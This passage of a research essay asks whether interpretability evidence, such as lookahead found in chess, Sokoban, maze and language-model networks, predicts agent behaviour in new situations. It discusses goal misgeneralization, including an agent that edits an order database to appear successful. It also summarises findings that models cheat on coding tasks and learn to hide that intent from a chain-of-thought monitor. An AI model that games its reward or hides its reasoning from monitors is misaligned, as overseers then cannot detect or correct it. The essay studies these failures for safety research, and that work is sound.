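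Failures occurred in simple planners as well as large networks. The researchers built three simple planners that performed about equally well before the change. The first stored values for every state and kept them all updated, and it switched to the other prize. The second updated only the value of the state it was in, so its values for other states were out of date. The third predicted what would happen two steps later, but on the assumption that it would keep behaving as it had before the change. The second and third planners failed to adapt, and mostly moved back and forth without reaching either prize. A model-free agent outscored them because it kept going to the old prize and collecting a reward of 1.

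The two large agents struggled because of the data their networks learned from. Keeping the old training data left the networks overestimating the reduced reward, while clearing it made them forget about rewards in the rest of the environment. This test was harder than the one at the fork because the agents had to discover the change themselves, whereas the planners were given this information. But a deployed agent may often have to discover changes itself too.

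A poor choice in a new situation is therefore weak evidence that an agent lacks lookahead. Similarly, Kuperwajs and colleagues argue that some behaviour that looks model-free in a common laboratory task may come from people planning with mistaken assumptions about how the task works.

### Lookahead and the agent's goal

Finding lookahead also doesn't show what the agent is trying to achieve. The formula for the value of an action contains a reward, r(s′), but the rest of the calculation is the same whatever that reward is. A van that plans ahead might be planning to deliver the parcel or to get it recorded as delivered.

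Someone who knows only that a chess engine searches ahead cannot tell which winning condition it is searching for. Mészáros and colleagues could not use Stockfish to play Horde, because it searches for checkmate and in Horde Black has no king to attack. They used Fairy-Stockfish instead, which supports chess variants and their different winning conditions.

If a planner has the wrong goal, making it better at planning can lead to worse results. Suppose the left prize has always been gold, and the full planner has learned to value gold prizes at 10. The designers replace it with a gold prize that is worth only 5 to them, and a barrier blocks the second step of the left path. A side track reaches the prize on the fourth step. If the planner's world model doesn't include the side track, it goes right and collects the prize worth 6, which is what the designers want. If the world model does include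 it, the planner values the left path at 0.9<sup>4</sup> × 10 = 6.56, more than the 4.86 on the right, so it goes round the barrier to get a prize worth only 3.28 to the designers at that distance.

*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) argues that a more accurate model of what its actions lead to should make an agent more competent in new situations, but can also help it pursue the wrong goal if its model of reward is biased.

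### Incompetent failure and competent pursuit of the wrong goal

An agent can fail in a new situation because it no longer does anything useful, as when the van drives up to the barrier and stays there. This is *incompetent failure*, and it can be dangerous, for example if the van stops on a level crossing. An agent can also keep its abilities and use them to achieve something its designers didn't intend, as the gold-seeking planner does. This is *competent pursuit of the wrong goal*, which AI researchers call goal misgeneralization. The paper on the CoinRun agent, *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, argues that this may be more dangerous than incompetent failure, because a capable agent can use its abilities to cause arbitrarily bad outcomes.

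A 2023 paper on CoinRun gives a more formal definition. An agent misgeneralises its goal if it behaves as though it were maximising some other reward both in training and in the new environments, but maximises the intended reward only in training. Read literally, this covers too much, because a van that waits at a barrier perfectly maximises a reward for waiting at barriers. To distinguish the two kinds of failure, the developers need a goal from which they can predict further behaviour. For instance, they could put another obstacle in the agent's way and see whether it finds a way round to the same end.

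Heuristics make incompetent failure more likely. A rule such as "go left" works because going left led to a good result in training. If going left stops working, the agent can't notice this and find another way. Lookahead makes competent pursuit of the wrong goal more likely, because the agent can work out new ways to reach whatever it values. It can also find options that nobody tested, such as editing the order database, provided its world model covers them. A heuristic agent would take such an option only if one of its rules happened to lead there.

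These are only tendencies, because an agent can pursue the wrong goal competently without looking ahead. In another goal misgeneralization experiment, an agent trained to open boxes with keys kept collecting keys in a new setting, even though it no longer had a use for most of them. A planner that valued keys for their own sake might do this, but so might an agent with good navigation reflexes and a rule to head for the nearest key. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* likewise applies the idea of goal misgeneralization to both model-free policies and planners.

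Lookahead can also produce incompetent behavior, as it did in the simple planners that moved back and forth between two prizes. Their values or predictions were out of date, and no sensible goal would have explained their behavior. Agents that use lookahead in some states and habit in others may fail in both ways on a single trip. For example, the van might plan an excellent route to the wrong address and then stop at a barrier on the way out of habit.

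## Finding out which mechanism a network uses

If the van plans some of its turns and makes others out of habit, its developers need to know which mechanism controls which turns. The argument's third premise is that internal evidence can help them find this out when the van's behaviour in tests doesn't. The best-studied cases are networks that play games. In a game, researchers can work out which future moves a planner would consider, then look for those moves in the network's activations.

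### Lookahead in a chess network

Leela Chess Zero (Leela) is a chess engine that combines a neural network with an explicit search through possible moves. The network can also play without the search: it takes in the current position and gives each legal move a probability. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied the network on its own in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*. It had a rating above 2600 on Lichess, and any lookahead had to happen inside its 15 layers.

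The researchers needed positions where heuristics were unlikely to be enough. They began with 900,000 puzzles that each had one winning move, and discarded those that a smaller, weaker version of Leela could solve. They also discarded puzzles that Leela itself got wrong, because they could test for lookahead only along a line of play they knew. This left about 22,500 puzzles. In one, White puts a knight on g6, Black has to capture it with a pawn, and White then gives checkmate by moving a rook to h4. The rook move is the third, counting both players' moves. If Leela chooses the knight move by lookahead, it should already represent the rook on h4.

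Leela has separate activations for each square of the board, so the researchers could patch one square at a time. They took the replacement activations from a slightly altered position, such as one with a piece removed. They picked alterations that greatly changed Leela's choice but hardly affected the weaker network, so that the patches would target whatever Leela had learned and the weaker network hadn't. At layer 10, patching the square where the third move would land reduced the log odds of the correct move by 1.88 on average, enough to lower a move's probability from 50% to 13%. (Log odds are the logarithm of p / (1 − p), where p is the move's probability.) The most influential other square in each puzzle, excluding the altered square and the square of the first move, had an average effect of only 0.55, enough to lower the probability from 50% to 37%.

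Transformers have components called *attention heads*, which move information between positions in the input. In Leela, these positions are the squares of the chessboard. One head in layer 12 often moved information from the square of the third move to the square of the first, as one would expect if the third move influences the choice of the first. Setting this connection to zero reduced the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of the puzzles. Removing the head's other 4,095 connections together had a much smaller effect.

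Some of Leela's other heads connect squares that a particular piece could move between. In the example, the researchers would block the rook heads from carrying information away from h4, so that Leela could not take account of what a rook would do there. This kind of intervention reduced the log odds by at least 1.5 in 60% of puzzles with longer solutions. This result best matches the definition of lookahead, because it suggests that the consequences of a future move affect the present choice. The researchers also trained a probe that identified the third move's square with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for the same kind of probe on a copy of Leela with random weights.

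For these puzzles, the findings probably favour lookahead by a good margin. A heuristic network might also encode something about h4, since a square from which a rook can attack the king matters even in the current position. But it is harder to see why such a network would depend so heavily on a connection from h4 to g6.

Jenner and colleagues claim only that Leela uses lookahead in certain positions. They selected puzzles that seemed to need it. In 83% of these, the opponent's reply landed on the same square as the first move, often to capture a sacrificed piece, compared with 47% in the original collection. The effects were weaker in puzzles without this feature, so the results are weak evidence about how Leela picks a move in a quiet position. The researchers also used the results only to explain moves Leela had already made, not to predict its moves in new positions.

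### How far ahead Leela looks

Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, applied the same techniques to longer puzzles and found signs of lookahead up to the seventh move. The probe's accuracy fell for more distant moves and was low by the seventh, though still better than on a random network. Leela seems to have a limit, like the two-step planner at the fork, but its lookahead weakens gradually instead of stopping at a fixed depth.

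The mechanism also depends on the type of puzzle. The head in layer 12 mattered most when the opponent captured on the square of the first move and the player's next move landed elsewhere, especially if that move gave checkmate. When all three moves landed on different squares, patching any single head had little effect. Another head seemed to do similar work in some longer puzzles, and was more active in those that did not end in checkmate. Leela may therefore use several mechanisms to look ahead, and a forecast for a new position could depend on which ones the position triggers.

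Cruz also collected 609 puzzles to study how Leela chooses between two good lines of play. Disrupting the square of one line's third move often made Leela more likely to play the first move of the other line. One would expect this if Leela compares the consequences of both lines. Jenner and colleagues had not tested whether it does.

Even so, Cruz could not rule out sophisticated pattern matching. The head in layer 12 seemed to respond to the same arrangement of squares in moves one to three and in moves three to five, so Leela may have learned a general pattern that it applies repeatedly. For a forecast, it matters less whether we call this planning than whether it works in positions unlike those in training, which Cruz leaves to future research.

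### When Leela finds a move and doesn't play it

A network can also use lookahead successfully and still choose the wrong move. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) fed the activations from each of Leela's layers directly into the part of the network that chooses a move, to see roughly what Leela would have played if it had stopped at that layer. They use the term *forgotten puzzles* for those where an intermediate layer favoured the winning move but the final output was a different one. Using much the same filters as Jenner and colleagues, they found 8,648 forgotten puzzles, compared with 23,601 that Leela solved.

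Even in puzzles it failed to solve, Leela appeared to compute the winning line and then override it in its last layers. When the researchers repeated the earlier experiments on these puzzles, they got similar results with somewhat smaller effects. Probes could read the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% for solved puzzles.

About 87% of the forgotten puzzles involved a sacrifice, and in 68% of them Leela chose a quiet move instead. The researchers suspected that its late layers had learned a general preference for safe play. To test this, they used positions from ordinary games to find a change in activations that would make Leela give less weight to its opponent's threats. Applying the change near the end of the network recovered 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. In a broader set of 10,000 puzzles, Leela solved 519 more but failed 129 it had solved before.

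This complicates the worked example about the van, which assumed that a planner would nearly always take the detour if it detected the closure. A network like Leela might detect the closure and compute the detour, but still wait at the barrier because its late layers favour waiting. Finding lookahead in the van's network should therefore raise the forecast by less than the example assumed, unless the developers also check what happens between the plan and the action.

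Sandmann and colleagues conclude that discovering a circuit is not enough to predict behaviour. This is true when the circuit covers only part of the mechanism. Someone who knew about both Leela's lookahead and its preference for safety could have predicted that it would struggle with sacrifices. The researchers had already seen this pattern in Leela's failures, so they did not predict it. Their change to the activations came closer to a prediction, because they derived it from ordinary play and then tested it on puzzles.

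*Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (Lin, Jin and colleagues, 2026) traces individual decisions in a newer version of Leela. It approximates each part of the network with a large set of simple features, many of which respond to something specific, such as an enemy knight. In one position, White could give checkmate by capturing a pawn on h7 with the queen. Leela gave this move a probability of 28.8%, less than the 35.8% it gave to a pawn capture. Suppressing the feature that detects White's own pawn on g2 raised the probability of the checkmate to 90.6%. Taking that pawn off the board raised it to 91.7%, even though the pawn seemed irrelevant to the checkmate.

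The two figures agree, which suggests that the researchers found a real cause of Leela's hesitation. They attributed it to Leela overestimating the need for defence. But they were explaining a hesitation they already knew about. They also compared the most influential features behind Leela's top two moves in a larger group of positions, and found that the features for the two moves overlapped by only about 7% on average. Leela therefore seems to evaluate different moves largely in parallel, which fits Cruz's finding that it considers more than one line.

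### Chess networks in unfamiliar positions

Answering Cruz's open question requires internal evidence from unfamiliar positions. Mészáros and colleagues tested a network on such positions but did not examine its internals. They trained it to copy Stockfish's moves, excluding from the training data any position with more pieces of one type than a game starts with, such as three white queens, or with two bishops of the same player on squares of the same colour. In puzzles with these excluded kinds of position, the network's move matched Stockfish's first choice 67.7% of the time, compared with 70.5% in familiar puzzles. In ordinary game positions, the match rate fell from 56.3% to 30.5% when there were extra pieces. On artificial boards with up to 15 white knights, it fell to 2%, though 90% of the network's moves were still legal.

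In the unfamiliar puzzles, the network made only four illegal moves, all with pinned pieces, which can't move because this would expose their own king to attack. Since 342 of the puzzles had a pinned piece, the network nearly always avoided this mistake. It could have done so by lookahead or by a good heuristic for recognising pins. The four errors might suggest that it lacked lookahead, because a player has to consider what the opponent could do next to notice a pin. But without an estimate of how well each type of network should do on these boards, the scores barely favour either.

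The behavioural results also vary between networks. A small chess transformer trained by Ruoss and colleagues was rated 2054 in standard chess but only 1539 against bots in Chess960, whereas the network trained by Mészáros and colleagues had similar Lichess ratings in both games. Jenner and colleagues suggest that a larger network from the Ruoss study may have learned lookahead, since it resembles Leela in design and strength. Patching experiments in both standard chess and Chess960 could help show whether weaker play goes with weaker lookahead.

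### Plans in Sokoban and a goal in a maze

Sokoban is a puzzle game in which the player pushes boxes onto targets and can't pull them back, so one wrong push can make a level impossible. Researchers have trained networks to play it using model-free reinforcement learning, which has no built-in planning. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush and colleagues, 2025) used probes to find a plan in such a network and showed that the plan influenced the network's actions. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) then worked out much of how a network of the same type stores and builds its plans.

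The network's memory has 96 channels, each a grid of activations corresponding to the game's grid. Taufeeque and colleagues inspected them by hand and classified 59 as *path channels*. If a square is strongly active in a channel for moving right, a box or the agent is likely to move right from that square later. When the researchers erased what the path channels had stored from the previous step, the proportion of levels solved fell by 57.6%. Doing the same to the other 37 channels reduced it by 10.5%. Because the two groups differ in size, the researchers also repeated the test on 37 randomly chosen path channels, which reduced the proportion solved by 41.3%.

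The network's weights extend each path one square at a time, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. Obstacles produce negative activations, which can spread back along a path and erase its last few steps so that another path can replace it. In effect, the weights encode where each move leads, so they form part of a world model.

This is stronger evidence for lookahead than the Leela studies, because it covers how the network builds and revises a plan as well as where it stores one. A network that followed a simple heuristic would have little need for these mechanisms. The account is incomplete because the researchers found no clear pattern in 21 of the 96 channels, but they found similar structures in four other networks they had trained separately.

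Taufeeque and colleagues also used the mechanism to extend the network's behaviour beyond the boards of 10 × 10 squares it had trained on. They reasoned that stronger path-extending weights would keep longer paths stable. After they multiplied these weights by 1.4, the network solved a 40 × 40 level. This was a prediction about a new situation, but it concerned a single level and a network they had altered. The van's developers would usually want to predict what it will do without such changes.

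*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) looked for a goal rather than a plan. It examined a network that controlled a mouse in a maze, taken from the research on goal misgeneralization that produced the CoinRun agent. The network had trained on mazes where the cheese was always in or near the top right corner. In other mazes, the mouse sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the corner. The researchers found eleven channels that tracked the cheese's location, and they could partly control where the mouse went by editing those channels.

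As in the Sokoban study, the researchers used the mechanism to predict the effects of an edit. The result supports attributing a goal to the network, since the cheese's encoded location helped determine the route, but it doesn't show whether the network looked ahead to find that route. Mini and colleagues also concluded that the network pursued several goals, depending on the context. "The mouse wants the cheese" would therefore be too broad a description, even though the network represents where the cheese is.

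### Planning inside language models

Language models write one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. For them, lookahead can mean choosing the next token partly on the basis of a later one. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) at the AI company Anthropic describe an example in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. They asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to write a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". Before the model began the second line, features for possible final words, including "rabbit", were active. After the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" feature, the model wrote a line with a different ending. When they inserted a feature for another word, the model could write a line that led up to that word instead.

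Other models may write the same kind of poem without planning it. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (Nainani et al., 2025) sets out criteria for telling planning from improvisation and applies them to Gemma-2-2B, a small model. Gemma-2-2B improvised on the poem task where Claude 3.5 Haiku had planned. On programming problems, it switched between planning and improvising, sometimes from one token to the next. Developers who know that one model plans its rhymes therefore can't assume that another does, or that the same model plans its code.

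Unlike the two studies above, *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* examines an agent moving through an environment. The agent, GPT-OSS-20B, sees a whole grid as text and moves one step at a time towards a goal. It made more mistakes when the grids were larger or had more walls, but rotating or reflecting a grid made no significant difference. Useless objects could also affect its route. When two routes were equally short and one had a useless key on it, the model picked up the key 67% of the time.

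The researchers trained probes to recover a map of the grid from the model's activations. The best probes identified the contents of about 70% to 75% of cells and usually placed the agent and the goal near their true positions. The researchers then checked whether the model's wrong moves would have been right on the recovered map. On 11 × 11 grids, 74% of them were, compared with 48% on 7 × 7 grids.

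If the agent acts on this map, its mistakes may come from a poor map rather than from a failure to pursue the goal. An observer who saw only the moves might easily have concluded that the agent was not pursuing the goal. But some of the matches could be due to chance, because more than one of the four possible moves can be optimal on an open grid. The researchers also did not edit the map to see whether the agent's moves changed, and they leave establishing causal links to future work. Their analysis offers a possible explanation of the agent's past mistakes but does not predict new ones.

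### Reasoning, memory and tools

GPT-OSS-20B writes out its reasoning before it acts, and this changed what the researchers could read from its activations. A probe predicted the first move correctly 40% of the time before the reasoning and 54% afterwards. But its accuracy on the first four moves fell from 13% to 9%, and the accuracy of the recovered map fell from about 75% to 60%. The researchers think the model shifts from representing the wider environment to representing its next action. It may also keep less of a plan in its activations once it has written one down.

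A *forward pass* is a single run of a network from input to output, which in a language model produces one token. The mechanism that controls an agent usually includes much more than this, and can include the agent's written reasoning, saved notes and tools. Suppose the van's network never looks ahead within a forward pass, but writes down three possible routes, gets a travel time for each from a map service and chooses the fastest. The van as a whole is using lookahead, but a search within single forward passes would miss it.

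Sandmann and colleagues report that the full Leela engine, given enough explicit search, finds the winning move in forgotten puzzles that the network alone gets wrong. The network's late layers still increase the amount of search required. Someone who knew only about the network might forecast that Leela would fail on these puzzles, when the full engine would just take longer to solve them.

Written reasoning is much easier to read than activations, but it may leave out what influenced the action. Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, gave models questions with a hint about the answer and looked at cases where the hint changed the model's answer. On average, the reasoning mentioned the hint in only 25% of these cases for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek R1. So the lack of any mention of an influence in a model's reasoning is weak evidence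 that the influence is absent.

The reasoning a model does write down can still be very informative. Baker, Huizinga and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, used one model to check whether another was cheating on programming tasks. The checker caught far more cheating when it could read the other model's reasoning than when it saw only the actions. But when the researchers penalised reasoning that revealed an intention to cheat, the model could learn to keep cheating without writing about it. Anyone who relies on written reasoning therefore needs to know whether training rewarded or penalised its content.

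Whether a model uses its written reasoning also depends on how hard the task is. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) argue in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that models need to write out intermediate steps for some hard tasks because they can't do all the work within a forward pass. If the van writes out a complicated detour, it probably uses what it wrote, but its explanation of a familiar left turn may have had no effect. The developers can test this by changing "north bridge" to "south bridge" in the text and seeing whether the van turns differently, much as researchers patch activations.

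For now, an agent's written plan is good evidence of lookahead if editing the plan changes what the agent does. Written reasoning that doesn't mention a hidden goal is much weaker evidence that the agent has none.

### Several circuits for the same data

Even a careful search inside a network may leave more than one explanation. Suppose the van has two components that can each choose its turns, one that works out routes from a map and another that stores familiar routes. They agree on every test, and the van still reaches the customer if the developers remove either one. If the developers look for the smallest part of the network that reproduces the van's behaviour, they could settle on either component.

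This would matter at the closed bridge, where the map component produces a detour and the stored routes don't. Both circuits explain the test data perfectly, but the developers' forecast would depend on which one they happened to find.

*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux et al., 2025) found this kind of ambiguity in small networks trained on simple logical tasks. Many different circuits could reproduce a network's behaviour, a single circuit could have several interpretations, and different algorithms could fit the same network. Because the networks were so small, the researchers could search for alternatives much more thoroughly than anyone could in a large one. Researchers who report one circuit in a language model may therefore have missed others.

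Internal evidence can still be useful despite this ambiguity. If every circuit that fits the data leads to the same forecast, the developers don't need to choose between them. If the forecasts differ, they can edit the activations so that the components conflict. For example, they could mark the bridge as closed in the map component, leave the stored routes unchanged, and see which way the van turns. The test would be artificial, but it could distinguish between two explanations that ordinary drives can't.

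### When a search finds nothing

Researchers may also look for lookahead and fail to find it. How much this should change the forecast depends on how likely they were to find it if it was there. In the worked example, a failed search reduced the planner's probability from 0.5 to 0.2, because the developers' method would probably have found the code for a later junction in a planner. If the method had only a 0.3 chance of finding it there, and still a 0.2 chance of apparently finding it in a heuristic agent, the result would be

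(0.5 × 0.7) / (0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.8) ≈ 0.47

and the search would have told them almost nothing.

The chess and grid studies show that a search can easily miss something. Cruz found that patching gave no clear sign that Leela used the opponent's future moves, although probes could read information about them. In the grid study, linear probes identified only 39% of cells, while more flexible probes identified about 75%. Researchers who had tried only linear probes might have concluded that the model had no useful map.

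Removing a single component can also have little effect if others have a similar function. Lin and colleagues found three features in different layers of Leela that carried information about the bishop that makes the checkmate on h7 possible. Cutting the connections from the bishop's square to h7 in all three reduced the probability of the checkmate only from 28.8% to 23.4%. When the researchers pushed the same features harder in the opposite direction, the probability fell to 0.7%, so the features mattered more than the first result alone would have suggested.

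Researchers can also miss a mechanism by testing the network on cases where it rarely uses that mechanism. Jenner and colleagues expected Leela to use lookahead mainly in positions that heuristics could not handle, so they discarded most of their puzzles before testing. If they had used random positions, a weak result could have meant that Leela rarely used lookahead in those positions, or that it looked ahead along lines of play they had not identified.

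The van's developers should therefore try the method on networks they know use lookahead before they treat a failed search as evidence against planning. They could build some by hand, varying where the plan is stored and how many components compute it. If the method finds the plan in nine out of ten of these test networks, failing to find one in the van's network is evidence against planning, provided that network is similar enough to the test networks.

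## Whether a mechanism found in testing still operates in new situations

Suppose the developers use a method that works on their test networks and find a plan in the van's network. Their evidence still comes only from drives on which the bridge was open. The argument's fourth premise is that the mechanism will still operate when the bridge is closed, and the developers' probability of 0.7 for this was a guess. Mechanisms sometimes weaken when conditions change, as TaxiGPT's signal for the taxi's position did late in long rides. A few studies have tested more directly whether mechanisms carry over, by studying a network on familiar inputs and then using the findings to predict its behaviour on unfamiliar ones.

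### Checking whether the usual mechanism is at work

Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, asked whether knowing how a language model gets its answers helps to predict when it will get them wrong. They worked mainly with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a fairly small model from Meta, on five tasks:

- giving the name that appears only once in a sentence
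- judging whether a price lies between two others
- naming the country a city is in
- answering multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a broad test of knowledge
- obeying an instruction to show no knowledge of the Harry Potter books.

For each task, they changed the input in two ways that made the model less accurate without changing how it should work out the answer. For example, they changed the currency symbol, added typing errors, used Chinese names, or relabelled options A to D as Alfa, Bravo, Charlie and Delta. Accuracy fell most on the names task, where rewording the question reduced it from 98% to 71%.

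Their best method, *counterfactual simulation*, is a form of activation patching. A typical sentence in the names task is "Then, Alice and Bob were working at the school. Bob decided to give a book to", and the answer is Alice. Earlier research had found that a model can solve this by working out whether the unrepeated name came first or second, then producing the name in that position. The method uses this finding in four steps:

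1. Take sentences that the model answers correctly, and find the activations that encode the position. Copying these activations from one sentence to another should change the answer in the way the position predicts.
2. Run the model on an unfamiliar sentence, such as one about two Chinese poets, and record its answer and its position activations. Suppose it answers with the first name.
3. Run the model on a familiar sentence where the answer is the second name, but replace its position activations with the recorded ones. If these encode "first" in the usual way, the model should now give the first name in the familiar sentence.
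4. Repeat this with other familiar sentences. The more often the expected name appears, the more confident the researchers are that the model's answer to the unfamiliar sentence was correct.

The idea is that a model still using its usual mechanism will probably still be right. If it produced its answer some other way, the recorded activations won't have their usual effect in the familiar sentences.

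The researchers scored each method by its *AUC-ROC* (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). This is the probability that the method gives a higher score to a randomly chosen correct answer than to a randomly chosen wrong one. If two correct answers score 0.9 and 0.6, and two wrong ones score 0.7 and 0.2, the correct answer scores higher in three of the four pairs, so the AUC-ROC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect method gives 1.

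Counterfactual simulation did best in 8 of the 10 changed settings, and its average AUC-ROC was 13.84% higher than earlier methods'. With Chinese names it scored 0.997. The model's confidence (the probability it assigned to its answer) scored at most 0.767.

The advantage of counterfactual simulation over confidence tended to grow as the model got worse at the task. In one version of the cities task, the researchers put two solved examples before each question. When both example cities were in Vietnam, the model was right 89% of the time, and confidence scored 0.90 and counterfactual simulation 0.93. When both were in Suriname, the model's accuracy fell to 72% and the score for confidence fell to 0.69, while the score for counterfactual simulation stayed at 0.93.

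Counterfactual simulation had little or no advantage over confidence where the researchers knew little about the mechanism. On MMLU, which covers subjects as different as international law and abstract algebra, they knew only how the model selects an option, not how it works out which one is right. With the questions in their usual format, counterfactual simulation scored 0.785 and confidence scored 0.810. After the researchers added a false option, "The correct answer is A", counterfactual simulation scored 0.810 and confidence scored 0.770.

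These results are good evidence that we can measure whether a mechanism carries over to new situations. They also show that carry-over can vary between inputs, since the model seems to have used its usual mechanism for only some of the Chinese names. But Huang and colleagues deliberately chose changes that left the correct way of solving each task intact. Their new situations are like repainting the bridge, and none is much like closing it, which changes where an action leads.

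The method also needs the new input and the model's answer to it, so the van's developers could use something like it to check a decision at the barrier before the van acts on it, but not to predict that decision months earlier.

Finally, the study predicts whether answers are correct, not what the model is trying to achieve. The CoinRun agent's mechanism for handling obstacles presumably still worked after researchers moved the coin, so checking for it might not have revealed a problem with the agent's goal.

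### Predicting a rule from familiar data

Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) looked inside their networks only on familiar inputs, so their predictions in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* are closer to what the van's developers need. They trained 270 small transformers to sort strings of brackets into true and false. Every true string in the training data had equal numbers of opening and closing brackets and was properly nested, like (()). Every false string had neither property, like (())). A network could therefore classify every training string correctly by counting the brackets or by checking the nesting.

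Strings such as ))(( have equal numbers of each bracket but in an impossible order, so they are true under the counting rule and false under the nesting rule. All the networks had reached at least 99% accuracy on familiar strings, but they differed widely on strings like these. Networks with one layer never learned the nesting rule, while those with two or three layers could learn either rule.

To predict which rule a network would follow, the researchers examined its attention heads. If a string has equal numbers of opening and closing brackets but is badly nested, the closing brackets must outnumber the opening ones up to some point in the string. In "())(", this happens at the third bracket. Some heads consistently attended either more or less to such points than to the rest of the string. Among networks with two or three layers, 96% of those with such a head on familiar strings followed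 the nesting rule on most of the unfamiliar ones. About a third of the networks that followed the nesting rule showed no such head.

Here two kinds of network had the same test results but later behaved differently, and internal evidence from the tests helped to tell them apart. The first four premises together would lead us to expect this.

But the researchers could often predict behaviour better without looking inside the networks. They fitted several predictors to 150 of the networks and tested them on the other 120. The predictor based on attention heads had an AUC-ROC of 0.85, while the one based on the number of layers and two other training settings had 0.95. When the researchers instead tested networks whose combination of settings was missing from the first group, the settings predictor scored 0.54, hardly better than guessing, and the attention-head predictor scored 0.73. Rohin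 Shah included both mechanistic details and the kinds of solution that training favours in his list of what arguments about AI risk might rely on. In this experiment, knowledge of training was more useful when the researchers had already seen what similar training produced. The van's developers may have only one van, trained in a way nobody has tried before, which would put them closer to the case where the combination of settings was new.

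Li and colleagues found a similar sign in 79 language models trained to turn English statements into questions. The training sentences all fitted two rules, moving the first auxiliary verb or moving the main auxiliary. The second rule is correct. For "My dog who doesn't sing does dance", moving the first auxiliary gives "Doesn't my dog who sing does dance?", while moving the main one gives "Does my dog who doesn't sing dance?" Models with an early attention head that attended strongly to the main auxiliary were more likely to apply the correct rule to unfamiliar sentences (AUC-ROC 0.76).

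### Four complications

The bracket networks also give reasons to be careful about assuming that a mechanism found in testing will carry over to new situations. The predictive heads were of two main types. *Violation-detecting heads* attend to the points where closing brackets outnumber opening ones. *Sign-matching heads* do this only if closing brackets also outnumber opening ones at the end of the string, and otherwise attend to the other points. Among networks with predictive heads, 81% had only the sign-matching type.

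The researchers ablated the attention patterns by making every head attend equally to all earlier positions. Networks with violation-detecting heads then followed the nesting rule less often, as expected if those heads helped apply it. But networks with sign-matching heads followed the rule more often, so the most common sign of the nesting rule came from heads that interfered with it.

Some heads also changed their behaviour, so a correct description of them on the training data would not have held on the new data. The unfamiliar strings all had equal numbers of opening and closing brackets, so a sign-matching head should have attended to the points where closing brackets were not ahead. But 25% of the heads that sign-matched on familiar strings switched to consistently attending to the opposite points. None of the violation-detecting heads did this.

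The effects of ablation on familiar strings also did little to predict its effects on unfamiliar ones. Ablation reduced accuracy on familiar strings by only 0.6% on average but had large effects on unfamiliar strings. The correlation between the two effects was just 0.24, where 1 would mean that they rose and fell together exactly. Li and colleagues suggest that the networks may have backup circuits that compensate for the damage on familiar data but become unreliable on unfamiliar data. If so, the van's developers could remove a component, see no change in a thousand drives and wrongly conclude that the component doesn't matter at a closed bridge.

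The last complication casts the most doubt on the fourth premise. Of the 30 one-layer networks trained without *weight decay*, a technique that pushes weights towards zero during training, 18 classified unfamiliar strings by the first bracket alone, labelling a string true if that was an opening bracket. They can't have relied on this heuristic for familiar strings, because it gets half of the false ones wrong. Many other one-layer networks appeared to use it for a time early in training. Li and colleagues think that the heuristic's circuit survived in the 18 networks, and that these networks learned to suppress it on familiar data but not on new data.

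Something similar could happen with the van. It might learn to head towards the customer early in training and to plan routes later. If the old rule survives but never controls a turn in the tests, the developers could correctly find that the van planned every turn. The old rule might still take over at the barrier, and their forecast would then be wrong even though their account of the planner was correct.

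### Whether prediction needs a mechanism

The sign-matching heads raise the question of whether the developers need to find a mechanism at all. Li and colleagues think an internal sign can be enough if it reliably accompanies the behaviour. They compare it to genetics studies that link red hair to differences in how people respond to painkillers. Doctors can use such a link without assuming that hair colour affects the drug. Similarly, the heads that interfered with nesting may have been a side effect of learning to nest, which would make them useful evidence of what the network had learned.

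Huang and colleagues take nearly the opposite view, arguing that only features the model *uses* can reliably signal how it will behave. In their experiments, probes trained on activations outside the known mechanism did much worse on unfamiliar inputs, scoring 0.541 on the Chinese names.

The two results are compatible because the studies predicted different things. Huang and colleagues tried to predict which of one model's answers were wrong. A signal the model doesn't use may correlate with correct answers in one format but not in another. Li and colleagues tried to predict which of many models had learned a certain rule. A side effect of learning the rule can help identify those models even if it plays no part in applying the rule.

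However, Li and colleagues knew what their sign meant because they had hundreds of networks and had seen how each one behaved on unfamiliar strings. The van's developers would need a similar collection of vans that had already encountered closed bridges. Even then, they would have to assume that the sign means the same thing in their van. AUC-ROC fell from 0.85 to 0.73 when the training settings were new, which suggests that this assumption becomes less reliable as the network becomes less like those in the collection.

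Knowing the mechanism can give the developers a reason for the forecast, even if they have only one van. If they know that the van's planner takes a list of open roads as input, they can work out what should happen when a road disappears from the list. With only a sign of what the van will do, they have to look up what happened before. Mechanisms are therefore more useful where there are few precedents, provided that the developers have described them correctly.

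### Descriptions that fit only familiar data

A mechanism found in testing can still operate in a new situation where the researchers' description of it is no longer accurate. Any description that a person can follow leaves out details, and those details may matter only in new situations.

Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, tested this by building the simplifications into working networks. They trained small transformers to predict closing brackets in strings with 20 types of bracket, nested up to 10 levels deep. The networks seemed to work out the depth at each position and then find the latest unmatched bracket at the current depth. The researchers simplified the second step by keeping only the few dimensions along which the activations varied most, then compared the simplified network with the original.

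With as few as four dimensions, the simplified network made almost the same predictions as the original on familiar bracket patterns. On unfamiliar patterns, the original was still nearly always right, but the simplified network often disagreed with it. A simplified version with eight dimensions failed in some strings at nesting depths of 11 and 12 where the original succeeded. Someone who took either simplification to be the real mechanism would have expected the original network to generalise worse than it did.

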